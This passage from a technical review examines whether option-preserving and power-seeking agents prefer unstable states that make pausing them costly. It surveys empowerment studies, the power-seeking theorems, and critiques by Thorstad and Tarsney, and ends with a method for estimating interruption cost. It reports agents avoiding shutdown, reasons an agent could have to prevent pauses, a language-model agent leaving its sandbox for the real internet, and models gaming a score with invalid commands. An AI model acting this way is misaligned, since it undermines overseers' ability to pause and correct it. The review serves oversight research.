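Here *S* is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow from state *x* over a horizon τ, and *T* sets the strength of the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that the calculation assigns every available path the same probability. In *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, Hewitt (2013) described a demonstration in which the force made a pendulum on a sliding pivot stabilize upside down. The news service Inside Science explained that far fewer future histories would remain if the pendulum fell.

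Unlike empowerment, the objective counts whole paths rather than end states, and it includes variety that the agent does not cause. The version that Tiomkin and colleagues tested on the pendulum leaves this variety out, so their result doesn't confirm the original proposal.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raised a more basic objection. Suppose time advances in discrete steps and the system receives random noise of the same kind in every state. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainties added at each step, and each of these is just the entropy of the noise:

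$$H(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid x_0) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} H(x_{k+1} \mid x_k) = n\,H(\eta)$$

The starting state does not appear on the right-hand side, so a path from the top of the pendulum has the same entropy as one from the bottom, and there is no force in either direction. Instability spreads out the end states, but all the randomness in the path comes from the noise. Kappen found that this holds however short the time steps are. In continuous time, the entropy has meaning only relative to a reference process, which Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. A suitable choice of reference process might produce the force they reported.

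The objection doesn't apply to the version by Tiomkin and colleagues, because they measure how clearly the agent's push stands out from observation noise, which depends on the state. Canessa (2013) made a different criticism in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, calling the claim that adaptive behavior maximizes the diversity of future paths "only partially true". The original simulation did produce an upright pendulum, but Kappen's argument leaves it unclear whether path entropy or an unstated modeling choice was responsible.

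### An agent that uses its options

An empowerment agent can sit at the top of a pendulum without ever using the options available there. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed an agent that values using them. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\bigr)\right]$$

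The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how varied their results are. The weights α and β set the importance of each, and the discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. In most experiments β was zero, so only variety in actions counted. An agent that picks evenly among five actions receives about 2.3 bits for that step, while one that always takes the same action receives nothing. Dead states allow only one action forever, which gives the agent a reason to survive.

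Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the occupancy agent with an empowerment agent on a cart-pole. The run ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The empowerment agent, which looked 0.6 seconds ahead, kept the pole close to upright and followed highly predictable paths. Its behavior was random only because of errors in the empowerment estimate. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side across a wide range of angles, which the researchers call dancing, and sometimes came close to the ends of the track.

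So an agent can value its options without settling at the unstable equilibrium, but it is no less dependent on constant control. In every position the occupancy agent used, the pole would soon have fallen if the agent had stopped correcting it. A leaning pole also has less far to fall than a vertical one, so pausing the dancing agent could cause a failure sooner than pausing the agent that stays upright, although Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did not test this.

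The comparison also included an agent with an ordinary reward of 1 for every step it survived. It too kept the pole near vertical, because that position was farthest from the failure angle. An agent that aimed to match a preferred distribution of states also avoided large angles. In this version of the cart-pole, an agent may therefore keep the pole upright because that position is unstable, because it offers more options, or because it is the safest. The same ambiguity affects the bicycle experiment, but not the one with the freely swinging pendulum.

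### Why these benchmarks can't show how common the tendency is

The researchers chose their test systems because balancing is difficult and useful, not to find out how often option-preserving agents seek instability. Tiomkin and colleagues treat inverted pendulums as simple models of human walking, and Nguyen and colleagues wanted a way for fallen robots to right themselves. In each case, an engineer would have picked the unstable state as the goal.

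Jung and colleagues acknowledge that all their continuous control tasks are "survival-type scenarios", in which the agent must avoid some form of death. They add that empowerment would fail at holding a pendulum at an arbitrary slanted angle. Nguyen and colleagues similarly say that their reward suits tasks related to unstable points and can't produce arbitrary behavior.

The choice of settings adds to the problem. Jung and colleagues looked for the shortest horizon that would "achieve the desired effect" in each task. They also say that the horizon, noise and time step have to suit one another, and that they knew of no way to set them except by trial and error. Because an agent's preference for instability depends on these quantities, this kind of search will tend to find settings that produce balancing, while a setting that left the agent hanging at the bottom would have looked like a mistake.

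Most of the systems are also variations on a pendulum, and Polani or Tiomkin is an author of each of the four papers by Jung, Tiomkin, Zhao, Nguyen and their colleagues. The cart-pole comparison by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues is valuable partly because it comes from a separate group. That group was arguing for a rival principle and still found that the empowerment agent stayed upright.

When the system had no unstable point, the agents went elsewhere. The ball in the box moved to the center, where it would stay if the agent stopped acting. In a grid of four rooms, the empowerment agent of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues alternated between the middle of a room and a food source. These cases suggest that option-preserving agents go to unstable states when those states offer the most options. None of the six studies used a sample of environments chosen without regard to balancing, so researchers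 can't estimate from them how often this happens.

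## Conditions under which the preference for unstable states weakens or reverses

An option-preserving agent has a reason to enter an unstable state only if that state offers more options than the stable ones within reach. The top of a pendulum does, at least when the motor is weak, but in other systems a stable state can offer more. Strong process noise removes most of the unstable state's advantage, as the one-dimensional example showed. The result also depends on whether the agent expects to be able to react, how strong it is, how far ahead it looks, and what else is in its environment. Researchers have studied these conditions mostly in grid worlds.

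### Scripted plans and reactive plans

Most of the agents described so far choose each move as they go, but they score a state using open-loop plans, which fix every action in advance. In a noisy place where one wrong step is fatal, nearly all such plans end badly, so the place gets a low score even if an agent that adjusted its moves to what it observed could move around there safely.

The grid world in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) shows how large this error can be. A narrow corridor leads into an open square whose cells alternate between two colors, like a chessboard. On one color the agent may only move left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action sends it to a trap, which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Permitted moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that follows a fixed sequence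 of actions soon loses track of which color it is on and makes a forbidden move.

Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for scripts of one to six steps. The square scored low, and its scores fell as the scripts got longer, so an agent using this measure would stay in the corridor. With reactive plans, the ranking reverses. An agent that checks its position before each move can always pick a permitted one, so the number of cells it can reach grows roughly quadratically with the plan's length, and the center of the square becomes the best place to be. In the experiment, the agent learned to travel to different places inside the square. The researchers don't describe a run in which an agent left the corridor for the center, so the preference for the center is inferred from the scores.

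The square can also make it risky for an overseer to pause the agent, because staying put is one of the forbidden actions there. If pausing makes the agent stay put, the pause sends it into the trap. This follows from the rules of the grid, but nobody tested it.

Agents benefit from reacting even where nothing is fatal. Gregor and colleagues also trained agents in ordinary grids where the environment pushed them in a random direction after each step. In a four-room grid 25 cells wide, agents with 25-step scripts could reliably reach about 5 different cells, compared with about 46 for agents that reacted. With noise like this, an agent that relies on scripts also gains little from longer ones. In an open grid 10 cells wide, doubling the script from 10 to 20 steps raised the number of cells it could reliably reach only from 3.7 to 4.1.

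### The Windy Bridge

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, worked out a version of empowerment that includes feedback. Ordinary empowerment measures how much a script determines the final state. Process empowerment lets each action depend on everything the agent has done and observed since the start of the plan, and it measures how much that whole history determines the final state:

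$$C_{\text{process}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\ I(S_{T+1};\ S_1,\dots,S_T,\ A_0,\dots,A_T \mid s_0)$$

Here *π* is a plan that has, for each step, a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. The plan starts in state *s*₀, and its last action, at *t* = *T*, leads to state *S*ₜ₊₁.

The main test is a grid world called the Windy Bridge. A bridge three steps long, with water on both sides, is the only connection between a narrow strip of cells on the left and a large open area on the right. An agent that falls into the water dies and has no empowerment. The agent can move in four directions, but with a fixed probability the wind moves it to a random neighboring cell instead. This probability is 30 percent in the map shown in the paper.

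Open-loop empowerment is moderately high on the left, falls toward the middle of the bridge, and rises again on the far side. It falls on the bridge because scripts don't adjust for gusts, and many end in the water. An agent that always moves to a higher-scoring neighboring cell can't get past this dip, so it stays on the left, although the open area would give it far more options. When Tiomkin, Salge and Polani scored the same map with process empowerment, the score rose steadily from the left side across the bridge, so the same step-by-step rule would take the agent over it.

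Without wind, the two measures are equal, because the agent's actions fully determine where it ends up and observing adds nothing. As the wind gets stronger, both measures fall and the gap between them widens.

In two further tests, the agent shared the steering with a simple controller. In the first, the controller always steered to the right along a hallway, which took some agents into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Adding moves that increased empowerment guided them around it. With 20 percent noise, this still worked for process empowerment but not for open-loop empowerment. The second test used a racetrack and a faulty controller that steered off the track at certain points, which would kill the agent. With 25 percent noise, open-loop empowerment failed almost completely, while process empowerment still kept the agent under control.

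Feedback therefore makes an option-preserving agent more robust, but it also makes a precarious route worth taking. The wind on the bridge is equally strong under both measures, but an agent that uses process empowerment includes its own future corrections when it scores the crossing. If an overseer pauses the agent halfway, it can no longer correct for the wind and could fall. This danger is an inference, because Tiomkin, Salge and Polani compared scores on the bridge and did not report how often a crossing agent fell.

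An agent may also avoid a precarious state only because its planning ignores feedback. It might start to enter that state after developers improve its planner, even though its objective and surroundings haven't changed.

Process empowerment has a flaw that could exaggerate the appeal of instability. Because the history includes observations, the measure counts some variety that comes from noise rather than the agent. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani acknowledge this and say they don't yet have a similarly convenient algorithm for a version without the flaw.

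Suppose that in the one-dimensional system from earlier, process noise enters at each of 10 steps, the sensor is perfect, and the agent can't act. Its ordinary empowerment is then zero, but the process formula gives 0.73 bits if the system is stable (*m* = 0.8), 1.66 if it is neutral, and 3.20 if it is unstable (*m* = 1.2). The formula subtracts only the noise from the last step, while instability amplifies the noise from all the earlier steps. An agent that maximizes this measure might therefore move toward instability that it can't influence.

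Some of the rise across the Windy Bridge may have the same cause. The chessboard world doesn't have this problem, because Gregor and colleagues measure only how well the final state reveals which plan the agent chose at the start.

### Agents that can reach everything

If an agent in a deterministic, finite world can get from any state to any other within its horizon, it can reach the same number of states from each one, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. The agent therefore has no preference for any state, stable or unstable.

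A five-by-five grid shows the transition. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and the table gives the number of cells it can reach.

| Horizon in steps | From the center | From a corner | Center's advantage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 25 | 22 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

As the horizon lengthens, the center's advantage over the corner grows at first, then shrinks, and at eight steps it is gone. A longer horizon can therefore strengthen or weaken a preference, depending on how large the world is compared with the agent's reach. The same reasoning applies to the agent's strength. If a motor could bring a pendulum to any angle and speed within the horizon, the top would offer no more options than the bottom. This fits the earlier finding by Salge and colleagues that an agent with a large power budget stayed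 at the bottom.

If some states are traps, the scores never become equal across all states. An agent that falls off a bridge can't return, so the trap states keep their low score at every horizon. A far-sighted, powerful agent would still avoid them but would be indifferent among the rest.

A preference can also survive if the horizon has no sharp end. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) measures the agent's influence on its state at a random stopping time, so places it can reach sooner count for more. In the paper's five-by-five grid, the average stopping time was about 20 steps, long enough to reach any cell from any other. The center still had the highest score, and the agent went there.

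### Why empowered states tend to be central

Researchers noticed long ago that states with high empowerment tend to be central, but mostly from examples. Ji, Levine and colleagues proved a general connection. Each way of behaving from a given state leads to a probability distribution over where the agent will be later. Take all of these distributions together, and look for a single distribution *q* that is as close as possible to all of them, meaning that its distance to the farthest one is as small as it can be. That distance is the state's empowerment:

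$$C(s) = \min_{q}\ \max_{p \in P(s)}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

*P(s)* is the set of distributions the agent can bring about from *s*. *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly *q* predicts outcomes that follow *p*. If an agent can go to any of 8 states with certainty, the best *q* gives each state a probability of 1/8. The divergence for each certain outcome is then log₂ 8, or 3 bits, the same value that counting the states gives.

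Empowerment is therefore the radius of the region of futures open to the agent. A state with a large radius is central in this sense, but it need not be in the middle of the map. In one experiment, picking up a key at the end of a hallway gave the agent access to other parts of the grid. The agent fetched the key before going to the middle of the room.

Ji, Levine and colleagues also express empowerment as a saving of time. Suppose an agent repeatedly starts from the same state and tries to reach a particular destination. If there are 8 destinations, it needs 8 attempts on average when it picks a plan at random each time, but only one when it uses the right plan. Empowerment is the average difference between the logarithms of these two numbers, which is again 3 bits.

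This explains why agents favor doorways, where the choice of plan decides which room the agent ends up in. In an eight-by-eight grid with a dividing wall, a doorway in the middle of the wall scored highest for an agent that looked about 2 steps ahead. When the doorway was in a corner, the centers of the two rooms scored highest instead. For an agent that looked about 20 steps ahead, the doorway scored highest in both cases. A longer horizon can therefore move an agent from the middle of a room to a doorway, and neither place is unstable.

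Another distinction is between gaining options and using them. Ji, Levine and colleagues describe a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A robot that gains options climbs to the top and stays there, while one that uses its options picks one of many routes down. They define potential empowerment as the control an agent could have from a state, and effective empowerment as the control that a particular set of behaviors actually exerts. Many algorithms that learn a variety of skills maximize only effective empowerment, so they give an agent no reason to climb the hill first.

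A hill's slopes can make its top both central and unstable. The center of an open room is just as attractive to an agent that keeps its options open, but the floor is flat. Even a hilltop is unstable only for some bodies, since a hiker on a broad summit has many ways down and doesn't slide when standing still. The theorem doesn't refer to stability, so we can't tell from a high score whether a state is unstable. That depends on what the system does under the null action, when the agent does nothing.

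Under the theory, empowerment depends on both the number of outcomes and how reliably the agent can reach them. In one example, a state with two perfectly reliable destinations has 1 bit of empowerment, while a state with three destinations that the agent reaches only 77 percent of the time has 0.57 bits. A stable state with fewer, reliable outcomes can therefore have higher empowerment than an unstable state with more but less reliable ones.

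In continuous worlds the link to centrality is weaker. Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that a state can have unlimited empowerment even if all its outcomes lie within an arbitrarily small region. For example, an agent that could place an object at a million distinguishable points within one millimeter would have about 20 bits of empowerment, while the 100 cells of a small maze would give it at most 6.6. An agent seeking empowerment might therefore pass up any central or unstable state for a place where it has very fine control over something trivial. Those options would be nearly useless for most tasks, because a reward that varies smoothly is almost the same at all million points. As with the pendulum, adding noise prevents this, so the choice of noise level matters here too.

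### What agents do in richer worlds

The pendulum offers few alternatives to balancing. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) tests what happens when an agent has more alternatives. Its method trains two policies. The first learns many skills, which are reactive behaviors that lead to distinguishable outcomes. The more skills an agent can carry out from a state, the higher the state's estimated empowerment. The second learns to move to states with high estimated empowerment. In each run, the agent first follows the second policy to gain options, then carries out a randomly chosen skill.

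The first test used a simulated walking robot called Ant in a closed arena with a ball. When all 42 variables describing the state of the robot and the ball counted as outcomes, the robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When only the ball's position counted, it walked to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In a third setup, a robotic gripper moved behind a group of blocks and stayed within reach of them. Where the same method led therefore depended on which outcomes the researchers counted.

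One variant of the method ran into this problem with continuous worlds when it learned to tell skills apart by tiny changes in the Ant robot's state. It scored highly without producing meaningful behavior, and the robot hardly moved. The standard version prevents this by adding noise to the states during part of the training.

The most complex test was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which a player collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies. The game has 22 achievements, and the agent unlocked 7 or 8 of them per run without being rewarded for them. The best earlier result for agents that explore without an external reward was about 5.5. Ji, Lin and colleagues state that their agent trained for 1 billion steps, but the settings they list give 2 billion, so it is unclear whether the two results used the same amount of training.

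The agent gathered wood and saplings, made tools at a crafting table, and avoided or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it also learned to build a shelter out of plants and tables when enemies appeared. The examples of gathering, tool use and fighting each come from a single training run, while the building examples are selected scenes from all five runs.

Achievements are also an imperfect sign of empowerment. A variant with a different reward unlocked more than 9 achievements, although its scores no longer estimated empowerment. The researchers also counted only the agent's inventory as an outcome, so it naturally collected materials. They did not want it to seek control over its own health or hunger, which could have included a skill for making its health worse.

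None of these agents needed to hold an unstable position to keep its options. A robot in the middle of an arena or a gripper behind some blocks would keep most of its options if it stopped acting. A shelter may even make a pause safer because it keeps enemies out, although hunger would eventually become a problem. These are inferences from the setups, since Ji, Lin and colleagues did not pause their agents. In the researchers' maps of empowerment, the highest score was again at the upright position for a pendulum and at the center for a ball in a box, which suggests that the system, not the objective, determines whether the preferred state is unstable.

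Agents in a simpler block world had behaved similarly years earlier. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, an agent that could pick up and place blocks estimated its options by sampling 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions. When a stream of lava divided its world, it put a block over the lava and crossed to the larger side. This world had no random disturbances, so plans fixed in advance were enough to make the crossing attractive.

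When lava spread across the whole surface, the agent usually built a small island. In the other trials, it dug a cave or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. It survived all of the roughly 50 trials. Sometimes the island was a single block on which the agent did nothing. There the agent was one step from death, but its state was stable, because an overseer could pause it without causing it to fall.

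In the same experiments, the agent's body affected which states it preferred. An agent that could climb built staircases, while one that could fly cleared blocks out of its way. An agent that could do neither usually stayed on the surface, because it could not have climbed back out of a hole. Its score still included the places it could reach by digging, even though digging would have left it with fewer options. A proposed alternative, sustainable empowerment, counts only states from which the agent can return. It would exclude one-way falls, but the agent would probably still prefer an upright pendulum, because the motor can swing a fallen pendulum back up if the horizon is long enough.

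### A checklist for a particular agent

The more of these conditions an agent meets, the less likely it is to prefer unstable states. Developers should check the conditions again whenever they change the agent's planner, its horizon or the strength of its actions.

- At the agent's own horizon and power budget, some stable state within reach, such as a doorway or a place near useful objects, scores at least as high as the best unstable one.
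- The agent can't influence the direction in which the unstable part of the system moves, and its objective doesn't count variety that comes from noise.
- Process noise is at least as strong as the agent's own actions.
- The agent scores states with scripted plans, and errors near the unstable state are hard to reverse.
- The agent can get from any state to any other before its horizon ends, and arriving sooner earns no extra credit.
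- The outcomes that the agent counts, such as the contents of an inventory, don't depend on the unstable part of the system.

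## Whether agents with ordinary goals, including language models, share the preference

Developers train most agents to pursue a particular goal, such as finishing a task or getting high ratings from people. Such an agent has no reason to value options for their own sake, but options may still help it reach its goal. Researchers call a subgoal *instrumentally convergent* if it helps with a wide range of final goals. If keeping options open is such a subgoal, agents with ordinary goals may head for some of the same states as option-preserving agents, though those states may not be unstable.

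### What optimal agents tend to do

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves several theorems about this. It uses finite Markov decision processes, which are model worlds with a limited number of states where the effect of an action depends only on the current state. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most discounted reward.

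In the paper's main example, an agent has three choices. It can enter a shutdown state permanently, enter a small room on the left, or enter one on the right. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The room on the left is the same except that the agent can stay in only one of its two states. Everything the agent can do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, but not the other way around.

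The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned among the states in different ways. Whenever a reassignment makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that makes going right strictly better. So, across all reassignments, at least as many favor going right as going left. Turner and colleagues mean this when they say that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions.

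The general result has two conditions. First, the possible patterns of future visits after action *a* include a copy of those after action *b*, meaning the same patterns with some pairs of states swapped. Second, the agent can reach the states involved only by choosing *a* or *b* now. If both conditions hold, *a* is optimal for at least as many reassignments as *b* at every discount rate. If *a* also allows a pattern that has no counterpart after *b* and is the best one for some goal, then *a* is optimal for strictly more reassignments of some reward functions.

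Another theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent could stay forever in any of several states, then whichever of those states we pick, most reward functions lead the agent to end up somewhere else. An agent can't reach any other state from shutdown, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is better than "game over" for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

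### How their measure of power differs from empowerment

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average success that an optimal agent would have from there across many possible goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

*V*\* is the discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state *s* under the reward function *R*. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

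Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and a very patient agent can pick any of *N* states and stay there. Its power is then the expected value of the highest of those *N* rewards, which is *N*/(*N* + 1).

| States to choose from | POWER | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 10.0 |

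Increasing the number of options from 100 to 1,000 adds 3.3 bits of empowerment but less than 0.01 of power. An agent with a goal of this kind would therefore accept much less risk or effort to gain those options than an agent that maximizes empowerment. Additional options would be worth more if high rewards were rare.

Turner and colleagues also give an example where empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an even or odd number of steps, so it never settles on a long-run value, whereas power does. Because empowerment counts only final states, it doesn't measure whether the agent can choose what happens on the way.

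Even a goal-directed agent does not always move toward more power. In another example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and a second action leads to one with a power of 2/3. When rewards are random, the second action is optimal twice as often as the first. An agent that already knows what it wants gains nothing by going out of its way to keep other goals within reach.

### Why instability needs a separate premise

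The theorems compare what an agent can reach and don't cover what happens when it stops acting. Suppose an agent at a junction has four actions: enter room A, enter room B, drop into a pit, or stay at the junction. In one version of the agent, being paused by an overseer has the same effect as staying. In another, it has the same effect as dropping into the pit. Both versions have the same available transitions, so the junction's power and the optimal policies are the same whether or not pausing makes the agent fall.

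Turner and colleagues' result therefore implies a preference for unstable states only if the states with the most options in the environment are unstable. That is true of a pendulum with a weak motor, but even there the theorems give little reason to expect the agent to balance it. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. For an agent that does not discount future rewards, any two states that can reliably reach each other have equal power, however many steps it takes, because the best long-run average reward is the same from both.

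If a motor can swing a fallen pendulum back up, the top and bottom are such a pair, ignoring noise. A patient agent with a random goal would then have no more power at the top than at the bottom. It also would not usually stay at the top, since that is only one of the states where it could remain. The agents that Tiomkin and colleagues built did stay there, but they scored states over half a second and had no goal to pursue afterwards.

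### Thorstad's objections and a partial reply

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that such theorems support fears of AI permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by any means. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. The claim about unstable states is much more modest than the one he disputes, but his three main objections also apply to it.

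He calls one of them premise shifting. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and a further argument is needed to show that this leads to disempowering people. The step from "has many options" to "needs constant control" also needs a further argument.

Another objection is that designers could easily remove the threat. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network where the agent can move among harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. One could reply that a clever agent would treat all of Dreamland as one state, but anyone who says this can no longer argue that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state. Either way, the result depends on how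 the modeler divides the world into states. Dreamland also needs no upkeep, so a designer could in principle offer an agent many options without any instability.

His most serious objection is that a trained agent's goals are not a random reshuffling of rewards. A person who could help an old lady, rob her, blackmail her or murder her has three bad choices and one good one, so most reshufflings of that person's values favor a crime, but that doesn't make the person likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

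Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and its answer was no, on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about how agents behave, because a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it does in the middle of a long task.

An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), criticizes the theorems for assuming almost nothing about the designers. It cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that under so few assumptions agents would favor only a few things, including preserving options and leaving less of the future to chance. These two aims can conflict in an unstable state, which may offer more options but leaves more to chance if control might fail.

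Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers part of this criticism. He drops the assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time and considers any agent that maximizes the expected value of the final outcome, with randomly generated preferences. If one position allows everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends what the agent can bring about in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept some risk to get there. Suppose the better position is worth *u*₁ to the agent, its current one *u*₀, and a failure on the way *u*₋. The agent takes the risk if the probability of failure *p* satisfies

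$$p < \frac{u_1 - u_0}{u_1 - u_-}$$

An agent that values a precarious state at 0.8, a stable state at 0.7 and falling at 0 would accept a risk of falling, *p*, of up to one in eight. An agent with an ordinary goal could therefore have a reason to enter a precarious state, if that state offers more. Pauses that would make the agent fall increase *p*. They make the state less attractive, but they also give an agent that is already there a reason to prevent pauses.

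Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents choose, because which position offers more useful options depends on the agent's goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one has a 100% chance of an outcome it likes in the first position and a 92% chance in the second. For an agent that likes only one outcome, the chances are 11% and 25%.

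He concludes that the argument predicts more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power than about agents in a world with many competitors. He doesn't argue that real agents' goals are close to random, so Thorstad's objection about reshuffled rewards still stands. The theorems are a reason to test whether trained agents keep their options open, but they can't replace testing.

### Measuring the influence of language-model agents

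Language-model agents act by writing text, for example to click a link or call a program. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how much such an agent's actions affect what happens later. They call the quantity effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[\,I(A_t;\,S_* \mid s_t)\,\right]$$

Here *A*ₜ is the agent's next action and *S*\* is the state a random number of steps later. The agent follows its usual policy π, with no search for the most informative way to act. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) explains that a figure calculated this way is only a lower bound on true empowerment.

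Counting states doesn't work for text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same situation. Song and colleagues therefore convert observations and actions into lists of numbers called embeddings. They train one network to distinguish what really came later in a run from observations in other runs, given the current observation. A second network does the same but also receives the action. The estimate is the average improvement from including the action. The method needs only logs of what the agent did and observed, not information about its goal.

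In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates ranked states much as exact calculations did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Results for reworded descriptions of the puzzle are less clear. The main text reports a typical error of 0.127 bits per state, but this is hard to reconcile with an appendix that reports an average estimate of 0.025 bits and a true average of 0.295.

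Agents with more influence generally did better at their tasks. Without the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. In tests of four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, influence and reward were strongly correlated on three of the four sites, but the correlation across all four was only 0.39. One model got a high score on the Reddit site partly because it left for the real internet in 40 percent of its runs. In a customer-service test, small models scored well by inventing invalid commands that produced many different error messages.

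The experiment closest to power-seeking involved a shop's administration site where the agent had to find a password and log in. GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for entering valid login details and −0.094 for entering invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error. But logging in was necessary for the assigned task, and the instructions printed in the appendix give the address of the page with the passwords. The result shows that the method can pick out influential actions, but not that the agent wanted influence. Song and colleagues also note that high empowerment need not mean power-seeking.

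They did not test whether agents prefer states that need continual upkeep, and their measure would be poorly suited to testing this. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, that action carries no information and the score is zero, however many options the agent has. An agent that kept an unstable system running by always making the one right correction would therefore score close to zero. The models are also old by now; the newest, o3, dates from 2025.

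### What an unstable state would be in software

Calculating a local Lyapunov exponent requires a way to measure the distance between states, and software has no natural one. Changing one character in a settings file may have no effect or may take down a server. What follows applies the physics to software by analogy, and none of the studies above tested it.

The simplest approach doesn't require a measure of distance. A software state is unstable if the agent could keep the system within its acceptable range, but the system soon leaves that range when the agent pauses and everything else keeps running. A server that crashes every hour unless an agent clears its memory is unstable. A file saved to disk and a permanent administrator account are not, although the account may give the agent far more options. A login that expires after ten idle minutes is in between, because the agent loses access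 but may be able to log in again.

Calculating a growth rate requires a measure of how far apart two states are. Embeddings provide one, but they may place "payment sent" and "payment not sent" close together despite the large difference between those situations. Ji and colleagues, in their work on the geometry of empowerment, discuss temporal distance, which is based on how long it takes to get from one state to another. For software, this could be the number of steps needed to repair a disturbance. For example, if other programs keep copying a wrong database entry, the repair might take one step at first, two after an hour, four after two hours and eight after three. The disturbance doubles every hour, which gives an exponent of 0.69 per hour. But many software failures don't grow like this. A reservation that lapses at noon remains valid until then, so the time left before it lapses describes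 the risk better than a growth rate.

| Part of the pendulum analysis | Does it apply to software? |
|---|---|
| Counting reachable outcomes | Yes, once someone decides which differences count |
| Null action | Yes, but other programs and users keep acting |
| Scripted and reactive plans | Yes |
| Exponential growth of disturbances | Only for errors that spread |
| Sensitivity matrix | No, because there are usually no derivatives to calculate |
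| Power budget | Only loosely, as a limit on permissions, money or number of actions |

The biggest difference is that a software agent, unlike a weak motor, rarely needs instability to amplify its actions. A single command can delete a thousand files whether or not the system is stable, and the agent's permissions are usually what limit it. Stored files and permissions, like the materials that game-playing agents collected in Crafter, can also keep options open without further effort. So there is no general reason to expect that the software states offering many options will be the unstable ones.

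An agent with an ordinary goal can also have a reason to keep its options open. Suppose an agent is booking a trip and holds seats on three flights, and each hold expires after 15 minutes unless the agent renews it. An agent that maximized its options could keep renewing all three holds indefinitely. An agent whose goal was to book the cheapest flight would buy that ticket and let the other holds lapse. It would have a reason to keep renewing them only while it was waiting for something, such as the customer's choice of date.

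## Estimating what it costs to interrupt an agent in an unstable state

Before pausing an agent, an overseer needs to know what the rest of the system will do in the meantime. If the overseer pauses the trip-booking agent, the seat holds lapse within 15 minutes. If the agent is balancing a pendulum, the overseer has a second or two. A simulation can give a figure for a particular agent in a particular state:

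1. Name the null action, which is what the agent's actuators or software do when someone pauses it or switches it off. A motor might go limp, hold its last torque or apply a brake.
2. Simulate the null action from the current state, with everything else still running. Include random disturbances, because a perfectly upright pendulum in a noise-free simulation never falls.
3. Measure the time to failure, meaning how long the system stays within safe limits after the pause. Repeat the simulation and use one of the shortest times, not the average.
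4. Compare this with the time a safe takeover needs, including the time to notice the problem, take control and steady the system.

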